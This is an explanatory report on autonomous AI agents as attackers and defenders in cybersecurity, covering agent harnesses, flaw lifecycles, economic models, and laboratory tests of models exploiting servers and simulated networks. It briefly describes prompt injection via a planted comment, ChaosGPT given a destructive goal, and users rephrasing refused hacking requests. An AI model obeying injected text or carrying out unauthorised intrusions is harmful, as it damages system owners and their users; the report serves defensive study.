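# Autonomous AI agents as hackers, and whether defenders can find and patch flaws first

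## How autonomous agents work and how software is attacked and repaired

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans, acts, reads the result and acts again without a person directing each step. Programmers use agents to write and test software. The same skills apply to computer security, because breaking into a system and repairing it both start with finding a flaw in it. Since 2023, security researchers have asked whether agents could break into large numbers of computer systems, and whether software makers could use agents to find and repair the flaws in their own code first.

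### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a programmer adds a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like open a file or load a web page. The model picks a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs. The harness then runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.

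Suppose a librarian asks an agent to change the Saturday opening time on the library's website from nine to ten. The harness sends the model this goal and a list of tools. The model writes a short plan and requests the file for the visitor page. The harness fetches it, the model writes a corrected line, and the harness saves the change. The model then requests the finished page to check it. The footer, which the librarian had not mentioned, still gives nine o'clock because the site keeps it in a separate file. The model revises its plan, corrects the second file, checks again and writes that the job is done, which ends the loop. Most harnesses also stop after a fixed number of steps or amount of spending, in case the model never finishes.

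Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, an early test on practice sites, that researchers have no agreed formal definition of an agent. They single out the ability to use tools and the ability to plan in response to what the tools return, which they say can be as simple as feeding each output back to the model. Their harness needed as few as 85 lines of code. With a different goal, the same code can search a program for mistakes on behalf of its maker or look for a way into somebody else's computer.

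### AutoGPT and the fear of automated hacking

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Fast Company reported that Richards had first wanted an agent that would email a daily digest of AI news, but found that existing models struggled with long-term planning. AutoGPT was meant to supply that planning from outside the model. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 list the tasks, order them and carry them out. It kept notes outside the model so that later steps could draw on earlier ones. The code was free to download and soon topped the charts on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work. Many imitations followed. Here, "AutoGPT-style tool" means any program that gives a model a goal, a memory and tools and lets it set its own sub-tasks.

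Agents raised worries about hacking because they could work without a person. Skilled attackers have limited time, which limits how many organisations they can target, and they spend much of it patiently checking what software a machine runs, how old it is, and whether any published flaw affects it. A program that did this checking unattended on thousands of machines would lift that limit. It also soon became clear that people would give agents harmful goals. Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, somebody had set up ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent instructed to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets, but nothing came of it.

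Little came of the benign projects either. The April 2023 essay *On AutoGPT* found that the program had accomplished next to nothing beyond some market research. Users described an agent that got distracted, went round in circles and left work half finished. The essay still welcomed the release. It argued that people would turn models into agents regardless of advice, so it was better that they did so while the models were weak and any malware attacks would be small enough to learn from. The alternative was an "agent overhang", in which someone wraps a much stronger model in the same code years later and the world meets capable agents all at once. Sarah Constantin, a sceptic discussed in the essay, held that such tools lacked a model of cause and effect and could not hold on to a goal as their picture of the world changed. The essay replied that years of tinkering with the wrapper would probably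 supply the persistence. Constantin was writing about threats to human survival, which would require far more capable agents than breaking into a poorly maintained server.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) measured the weakness that November with 466 questions that people find easy but that take several steps to answer, such as finding the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a government website. One of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be biased against agents.

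| Share of questions answered correctly | Up to about 5 steps | About 5 to 10 steps | Longest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

On the middle group of questions, AutoGPT did worse than the same model without tools, and it took nearly twelve minutes per question, longer than the people did. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly responsible. Compounding errors probably contributed too. If an agent gets each step right nine times in ten and never corrects a mistake, its probability of completing ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At seven times in ten, the probability is under 3%. The loop helps only when the model detects what went wrong, as with the library's footer, and GPT-4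 often failed to do so.

Two years later, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of many models and harnesses, answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. AutoGPT's average over the full set works out at just under 5%. Better models seem to account for much of the gain. GPT-4.1's scores in two different harnesses were within a point of each other, while changing the model in a single harness moved the score by as much as 15 points.

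By late 2026 the strongest agents could finish well-specified tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reported the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Agents remained weaker at work that can't be graded automatically. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none of these useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models attempted tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's employee standard.

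METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's running time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer tasks.

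METR's definition treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them out. Trying the same simple check on a thousand organisations is this kind of work, so an agent with a modest time horizon could damage many easy targets well before it could manage a long operation against one well-guarded network.

### The life of a flaw

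A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. Most of the other terms in this field describe stages in a flaw's history, and an invented example shows them in order.

A small company sells appointment software to dental practices, which install it on their own computers. In March 2023 one of its programmers adds a page where patients can download their letters, but forgets to make the program check that each letter belongs to the patient requesting it. Nobody notices the mistake for three years. Patients' letters are at risk that whole time, because anyone who finds the mistake can use it and the company doesn't know there is anything to repair.

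On June 1, 2026, an outside researcher finds the flaw, builds a harmless exploit to prove it, and reports it privately. The company's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, gave the researcher a reason to look. The company could also have paid for red teaming, in which specialists, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find and repair its weaknesses. The programmers spend June reproducing the problem, writing a correction, and making sure that it breaks nothing else. On July 1 they publish a notice and release the patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

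Attackers also learn from the notice that the flaw exists, and by comparing the old version with the new one they can work out roughly where it is. For a while, the patch therefore protects the practices that install it but increases the danger for the rest. The time to patch is the time between a patch's release and its installation on the systems that need it. One practice installs the patch on July 3, two days after its release. Another takes sixty days, until August 30, because the person who looks after its computers is away.

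Suppose the first known attack comes on July 6. The time to exploit, which runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, is then five days. The quick practice is already safe, but the slow one stays open for another 55 days to a method that criminals are using. From July 1, the mistake is a known flaw, or n-day (some papers write "one-day"), which means that it is public, usually has a patch, and is still open wherever nobody has installed the patch.

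If the first attack had come on June 20, the time to exploit would have been minus eleven days, and the flaw would have been a zero-day, one that attackers use before the maker has issued a patch. Neither practice would have had a patch to install. Recorded times to exploit include only attacks that somebody noticed, so the real times may be shorter.

How soon a patch is installed depends on how the software reaches its users. If the company ran the program on its own servers and the practices used it through a browser, release and installation would fall on the same day. If a device's maker has gone out of business, the flaw stays open until someone unplugs the device. Some weaknesses have no patch at all. "Weakness" is the broader term for anything that lets an attacker in, including guessable passwords and services that someone exposed to the internet by mistake. In those cases the software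 works as its makers intended, and only the owner can fix the problem.

Agents could change nearly every date in this story. An attacker's agent might find the flaw in 2024, or cut the five days after the patch to a few hours. The company's own agent might catch the mistake the same afternoon the programmer made it, or shorten the delay that lasted through June. But faster discovery would not shorten the delay caused by the absent administrator.

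### The stages of an intrusion

Getting through a flaw is often only the beginning. Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, though they draw the lines in slightly different places:

- In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what systems the target has and which of them look weak.
- Initial access is the moment the attacker gets into one of them.
- Persistence means securing a way to come back later.
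- In privilege escalation, the attacker gains more rights than the first account had.
- Lateral movement takes the attacker from that machine to others on the same network.
- The attacker then acts on the objective, for instance by stealing data or locking it up for ransom.

Reading other patients' letters through the dental software would take only a couple of these stages, while shutting down a hospital for ransom might take all of them, and the defenders would have a chance to notice at each. A report that an agent "hacked" an organisation can therefore describe very different feats, depending on how many stages the agent completed and how much a person did in between.

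### Skill, cost and speed

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an agent has the skill to break into a system. Fang and colleagues counted an agent as successful if at least one of its five attempts to exploit a flaw worked, reasoning that an attack needs to succeed only once. This is a sensible standard for skill, but it doesn't measure what the failed attempts cost or whether real targets would have noticed them.

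Whether an attacker can afford to use an agent against many targets depends on what it costs to run, and that cost can differ even between agents of similar skill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports two agents that scored almost the same on GAIA, 64.8% and 64.2%, but the first run cost $666 and the second $122. A criminal who sends agents against thousands of small firms will care more about that difference in cost than about the 0.6-point difference in score.

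Even if agents turn out to be both skilled and cheap, it will still be unclear whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them, because the dental company can run the same agents on its own code before it sells a copy. But the company needs more reliable agents than an attacker does. An attacker whose agent fails half the time can try somewhere else, while a company can't ship patches that break its customers' bookings half the time. Someone or something has to check each patch, and then the customers still have to install it.

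The remark that all this is "vulnerable to obvious attacks" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the targets or the agents. The targets in question are organisations with guessable passwords and old, unpatched software, which an agent could break into without being especially clever. Agents are vulnerable because they act on what they read, including text written by strangers. If a visitor to the library's website had left a comment telling any AI agent to delete the page, a model might have followed it along with the librarian's request. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A harness can also contain ordinary software flaws, as researchers found in AutoGPT.

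Attackers and defenders can each exploit weaknesses in the other's agents. A company that runs an agent on its private code gives outsiders something new to attack. But a criminal's agent has to read whatever its target shows it, so the target can write text intended to exploit the agent.

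## Economic and mathematical arguments about who gains

### The break-even rule

A criminal who hacks for money will keep attacking as long as the chance of success times the value of a breach exceeds the cost of an attempt.

Suppose a small accounting firm would pay $2,000 to get its files back, and its ordinary precautions stop 98 out of 100 attacks. An attempt is then worth an average of $40 to a criminal. If each attempt takes a skilled person a day and costs $500, nobody will bother. If an agent can do it for $5, the criminal earns an average of $35 per attempt. Ten thousand attempts on similar firms would cost $50,000 and bring in about $400,000 from 200 victims. A bank whose records would fetch $5 million was already worth a $500 attempt, even if only one in a thousand succeeded, so cheaper attempts make much less difference to the bank.

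*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same rule from the defender's side. If *c* is the cost of an attempt, *b* the benefit of a successful one and *p* the probability that the defender blocks it, attacking is unprofitable when *p* > 1 − *c*/*b*. To make attacks unprofitable, the accountants have to block more than 75% of attempts if each costs $500, and more than 99.75% if each costs $5.

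A skilled attacker who spends time on a small accounting firm has less time to attack a bank, so small firms could escape attack even when attacking them would have been slightly profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who is technically able but short of labour and wants the largest total profit from many different victims. For such an attacker, an agent that fails most of the time is still worth running. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that agents would enable attacks by people who could never have carried one out before, provided they can get access to a model that will help.

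The rule leaves out costs that come after the break-in. Attackers still have to negotiate the ransom, launder the money and avoid arrest, and cheaper attempts don't reduce those costs. Also, not every attacker wants to launch many attacks. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) generally predict more attacks as AI improves, but fewer from the most capable espionage groups using current systems.

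Repeated attempts on one target also raise the chance that someone notices. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled this for phishing, in which an attacker emails staff in the hope that one of them will click on something harmful. They assumed that a single click lets the attacker in and that a single alert exposes the whole campaign. The chance of getting in unnoticed with *N* emails is then

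[1 − (1 − click rate)^*N*] × (1 − alert rate)^*N*

The first factor rises with every email and the second falls, so the attacker's chance of success peaks at a certain number of emails. With a click rate of 3%, typical of mass mailings, the peak is a 28% chance, at 26 emails. If AI raises the click rate to 30%, which careful human writers can achieve, nine emails give an 84% chance. (The formula yields 84% only if staff report the better emails at a rate of 0.5%. At the 1.5% printed in the report's table, it yields 77%.) If automatic detectors also improve enough to catch a quarter of the emails, the peak drops back to 28%, at only two emails.

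Lohn and Jackson expected little change for organisations that attackers already target heavily, because a person could write two phishing emails, or even nine, by hand. They expected more change for organisations that had been too obscure for attackers to spend time writing a good email.

### Whether flaws run out

Cheap attempts help attackers less when fewer flaws remain to exploit. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers hold 50 of them, and defenders find and repair 300. If the two sides searched independently, each of the attackers' flaws has a 30% chance of being repaired, so the attackers lose about 15 and keep 35. If the program had 100,000 flaws, the attackers would lose an average of only 0.15 flaws from the same 300 repairs. The result also depends on where the two sides look. If they use similar tools that find the same flaws, the defenders' 300 might include 40 of the attackers'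 50.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004 and published in 2005, doubted that the hunt for flaws was worth the effort. Consider a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody seems to be exploiting. Reporting it leads to a patch and, as with the dental software, to attacks on everyone who is slow to install it. Call the cost of those attacks *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability *p*. In that case the attacker exploits it privately for a while, at a cost of *C*priv, and the public attacks follow once the secret is out. Reporting therefore reduces the harm only if

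*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If private exploitation does a fifth as much damage as public exploitation, *p* has to be above 83%.

Rescorla looked for evidence about *p* in a US government database of flaws. If searching uses up a program's flaws, reports about any one release should become rarer as it ages. Reports for four operating systems, with between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, showed no reliable decline. Pooling 1,391 flaws from many programs did show a decline, with a half-life of about three years (Rescorla gives 2.5 in one place and 3.5 in another), but Rescorla thought the pooling exaggerated the effect. Rescorla advised spending somewhat less on finding flaws and more on patching quickly and recovering from attacks, but thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

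The data had a serious weakness, because people who report a flaw often check only recent versions, which can make an old flaw look new. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security, to find when it was introduced. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years and counted 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the first version. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they estimated from a fitted model that about two-thirds had been found. The number remaining was therefore falling, but slowly, and half of the original flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find.

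Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and some of the fall may mean that fewer people looked. They also deliberately chose a favourable case, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects wouldn't either. A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, found that both OpenBSD, over 22 years, and the Firefox browser, over nine, became safer with age. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so new code can keep adding flaws while old code improves.

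Agents would change every term in Rescorla's inequality. When many people can run the same model on the same code, *p* should rise. *C*priv should rise as well. In a June 2004 exchange with Rescorla on a cryptography mailing list, Birger Toedtmann objected that the paper treated private exploitation as a few people working by hand and so left out automated, large-scale attacks. Both changes strengthen the case for hunting flaws. But agents that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours also raise *C*pub, which weakens the case for hunting flaws in software that people already use. A flaw that the maker catches before release has no *C*pub, because nobody has installed the faulty version.

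### When both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. Their model of software flaws makes three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are independent, no new flaws appear during the contest, and each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until none are left. If there are *N* flaws, attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, the attackers end up with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defenders have missed. This is the calculation behind the 35 flaws in the example above. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives:

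| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws left to the attackers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides get better tools, attackers benefit until each side finds half of the flaws, and defenders benefit after that. The two sides mostly find different flaws at first, but the defenders eventually find so many that little is left for the attackers to discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, whose second half is worth far more than its first because an invader can walk round an unfinished wall. They also found that if the two sides' discoveries overlap, the overlap favours the defenders from the outset, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they thought the defenders would clearly win if they could find the large majority of their flaws faster than programmers added new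 ones.

However, the model counts only zero-days. It excludes a flaw as soon as defenders find it, which in effect assumes that every customer installs the patch that day.

Lohn and Jackson model the supply of flaws differently, with the rate of discovery after searching for a time *t* proportional to *t*^−*k*. A larger *k* means that discoveries decline faster. Drawing on earlier studies, they set *k* at about 3 for basic fuzzing, in which a program feeds software varied inputs until something breaks, and about 0.4 for a crowd of human researchers. When *k* is above 1, the total number of flaws a searcher can find has a limit. With *k* = 3, three-quarters of all the flaws found after the first day are found on the second. There is no such limit when *k* is below 1, and with *k* = 0.4 each doubling of the search time increases the total found by about 50%.

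They concluded that a tool which is merely faster helps defenders, because the maker can find every flaw the tool is able to detect before selling the product, while a tool that keeps finding new flaws, as people do, may do more harm than good. The second claim is less certain. Such a tool does harm if it finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model it also gets defenders past the halfway mark. Agents seem likely to be faster than people and more inventive than fuzzers, so their value of *k* matters a good deal.

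The third model in Lohn and Jackson covers the race between patches and exploits, which Garfinkel and Dafoe left out. It uses measurements from before 2022. About 80% of flaws had a patch by the time they became public, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. But after 100 days, only about half of machines had the patch for half of the flaws. Because installation was the slow step, writing patches instantly would lower the peak share of exposed machines by only about 13%, while installing them five times faster would lower it by about 25%. If attackers could write exploits instantly and defenders could write patches instantly, 30% more machines would be exposed at day 100 than if neither could. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as it works, but administrators have to make sure that a patch won't break something else.

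Models published in 2026 focus on repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) assumes that each organisation has a limited repair capacity and a pool of flaws that keeps refilling. In this model, faster discovery lengthens the repair queue, staff get worse at picking out the urgent cases, and the backlog leaves the organisation more exposed to attack. Aspen Digital reported in 2026 that some volunteer maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send them its findings more slowly. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers gather around each unpatched flaw, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

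*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) derives a threshold above which a rational attacker gives up. The defender's rate of finding flaws times its rate of repairing them must exceed *vr*/*c*, where *v* is the value of access to the attacker, *r* is how productively the attacker searches, and *c* is the cost of searching. If agents halve *c*, the threshold doubles. The defender can meet it by doubling either rate or by raising both by less. Below the threshold, a better defence can at first make an attacker search harder to keep up. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a similar result for spending on AI, because the more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains by investing in ways to defeat it.

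### The warning and the owners' advantage

Three veterans of computer security, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They wrote that agents were already automating most stages of an intrusion and might tip the balance, which had long favoured attackers, "completely" their way. In their view, an agent only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it is no better than the best human hackers, and they expected agents to excel eventually in all four. Average criminals would then have abilities that had been rare, and defenders would lose the time they had relied on between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks.

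Much of the evidence that Adkins and colleagues cite concerns agents that find flaws in competitions and for bounties, and they acknowledge that defenders can use such agents too. The second half of their essay describes how defence might develop, which they call speculation. Software firms would routinely use agents during development to find and repair most flaws before release. Later, customers might have agents patch products without waiting for the maker, which raises questions about who is liable when such a patch fails.

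The case for defenders is that the owner of the code has advantages attackers lack. A software firm can run the same agents as attackers before it sells a copy, and it has the source code, design documents and tests. One repair also permanently removes a flaw for every attacker, while each attacker has to keep finding new ones. If the number of flaws is finite and the firm checks new code before shipping it, these advantages add up over the years.

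The advantages in finding and patching flaws belong to the firm that makes the software, but most victims only use it. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner cannot repair the scanner's code, and finding software flaws does not help a town hall with a guessable password. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, recommends identifying the targets that are especially exposed instead of trying to settle whether AI favours attack or defence overall. This approach fits the economic and mathematical models better, since in nearly all of them the answer depends on the victim.

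Several of the disputed quantities are measurable. For small firms, the important one is the attacker's cost per successful breach, including failed attempts, compared with what the victim is worth. So far only a few incident reports give any idea of it. Having a newer agent search code that an older one has already searched should show whether flaws run out. Few new serious flaws would mean that they are running out, while as many as before would leave Rescorla's doubts standing. The share of flaws used in real attacks that defenders' agents had independently found gives an estimate of how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Software firms can also measure whether they remove flaws faster than their programmers and coding agents add them.

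The remaining measure is the time to exploit compared with the time to patch. Software makers have the least influence over this measure once a patch is out. They could win on every other measure and still lose on this one, in which case zero-days would become rare and attackers would rely on known flaws in systems that nobody had updated.

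## Laboratory tests of attacking agents

The break-even rule depends on an agent's chance of success and its cost per attempt. A group at the University of Illinois published early estimates of both in 2024. Since then, researchers have tested far stronger models on harder targets, from single servers to simulated company networks.

### The Illinois experiments of 2024

Fang and colleagues built practice websites, closed to real users, with 15 flaws that ranged from easy to hard. An agent had ten minutes to reach a set goal, such as stealing a user's private information, without being told which flaw to look for. GPT-4 reached the goal in 42.7% of its attempts, and it exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) at least once in five attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exploited none.

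GPT-4 cost about $9.81 per website with failed attempts included, or a little over $4 per attempt. Fang and colleagues thought a human expert might cost as much as $80. The agent's success rate fell to 13% without the detailed instructions and six public documents on web security that the researchers had supplied.

The group's next test, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), used 15 known flaws in real software. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts. The nine other models exploited none. An average attempt cost $3.52 and 40% of attempts worked, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. Half an hour of an expert's time would cost an estimated $25.

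Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of them, a 7% success rate overall. It usually settled on one kind of attack without going back to try another. The group then built teams in which a planning agent hands out work to specialised agents. According to a 2026 overview by the website AppSec Santa, these teams did 4.3 times as well as single agents on flaws that nobody had described to them. That is a large gain, but four times a rate as low as 7% would still leave most flaws unexploited.

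### Objections and follow-up tests

Critics objected that 15 flaws were too few to support a general claim. Thirteen successes out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The sample was also not random, because the group could include only flaws it managed to reproduce in open-source software.

Critics also noted that the agent could search the web, so it might have found a published account of how to exploit a flaw instead of working it out. GPT-4 could not have memorised most of the answers, because 11 of the 15 flaws became public after its training data ended. It exploited nine of those 11. It could still have looked answers up, although many public notices contain no step-by-step instructions. Outsiders could not easily repeat the experiment, because the group left its instructions to the agent out of the published paper.

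AppSec Santa reports that agents exploited only 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, a 2025 collection of real published flaws. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, criticise CVE-Bench for telling agents where the target was and what to achieve, and in some cases almost exactly how. A lack of information is therefore unlikely to explain the low score, so the 87% figure from 2024 was probably due in part to the choice of flaws.

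Later testing better supports the distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 flaws and scored the two skills separately. The agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws when given an accurate description, but found about half on their own. The comparable figure for GPT-4 in 2024 is the third of flaws it identified, not the 7% it both found and exploited. Agents have improved at finding flaws unaided, but for the five tested here this was still harder than exploiting them.

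### Nineteen models against 300 servers

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a much larger test. They chose 30 known flaws from 2015 to 2025, each of which can give an attacker full control of a server. They put each flaw on ten servers, alongside either one or three up-to-date programs with no known flaw. The agent received only the server's address. It succeeded if it gained working control of the server in at least one of three attempts, each limited to around 40 minutes or 40 steps.

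| Model | Open-weight? | Success with one safe program | Success with three safe programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (lowest of the 19) | Yes | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The open-weight models scored zero in 2024, but one of them has now beaten GPT-5.2. This matters for misuse because no company can block requests to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The scores also tracked general ability closely. Among the 14 models with a score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, the correlation was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. Developers who improve a model's general ability therefore seem likely to make it better at hacking too, even if they don't intend to.

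The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, so the test provides less evidence than its size suggests. The agents also had a standard toolkit that includes ready-made exploits. Gemini 3 Pro, whose knowledge ended in January 2025, took over a server through a flaw that became public in April 2025, because the toolkit contained the exploit. The test therefore mostly measures whether an agent can recognise a known flaw and apply a public method to exploit it. This skill is modest, but it is what an attacker needs against an unpatched server. The newest model in the test dates from December 2025, so the best current models would probably score well above 69.3%.

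Taking over one server is also only the start of most serious intrusions. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) compares the result with CAIBench, a collection of security tests. Models answered about 70% of CAIBench's knowledge questions correctly but scored only 20% to 40% in scenarios with several steps.

### Attacks with many steps

*AGENTCYBERRANGE*, by another Fudan group (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on targets closer to a real company. One part has 110 flaws, 18 of them zero-days, spread over 15 real web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that lead nowhere. The group tested six models from 2026 and gave each agent only a starting address.

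GPT-5.5 did best. On average, it found 16.1% of the web flaws and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Older models scored much higher on the 300 servers, which shows how much results depend on the target. The web agents failed mostly because they explored too little. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the front page, but 11% of those six away. Inside the networks, agents wasted steps on machines with nothing to exploit, and often failed to search what they had already captured for information that would have let them into the next machine. With detailed hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web flaws and 46.3% on the network tasks. The agents also found some real flaws that Liu and colleagues had not known about, including a zero-day in the popular program ComfyUI.

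The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has followed progress for longest on comparable tasks. It uses time horizons, as METR does, but requires 80% reliability instead of 50%. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. Its estimate from the previous November had been eight months, or a little under threefold per year. Leaving out any single model changes the newer figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

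Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and came close to the limit of what the test could measure. AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), a cap it keeps low so that it can compare models over time. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

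AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a whole attack. It counts a run as solved only if the agent reaches the final goal.

| Range | Type of network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
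| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy results are from December 1, 2026. GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems without instructions on how to do it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

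GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a bank's stolen records would sell for $5 million, an attacker spending $168 per attempt would break even if about one in 30,000 attempts succeeded, not counting costs after the break-in.

The jump from no solved runs to all of them probably exaggerates how much the models improved. Errors compound over a long attack, so an agent that gets each of 30 steps right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake finishes about 4% of its runs, while at 99% per step it finishes about 74%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of tasks, many of which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and found a large but less dramatic change. In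 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". (Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide.)

### Company ratings and released models

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Luo and colleagues complain that the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out many details of the harness, the targets and the scoring, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or compare them.

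OpenAI summarizes its results as a rating. One way for a model to reach "Critical" is to be able to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "High", the level below. Success on Zero Energy would not by itself meet that definition of Critical, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network and the definition requires many real systems.

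AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to talk the models into forbidden hacking work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user can rephrase a refused request and try again, but repeated attempts give OpenAI's monitoring more to detect.

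Refusals can also distort test results. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of the network runs by Liu and colleagues, who left those runs out of its score. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill, but for a criminal using the same model, they would have been failures.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

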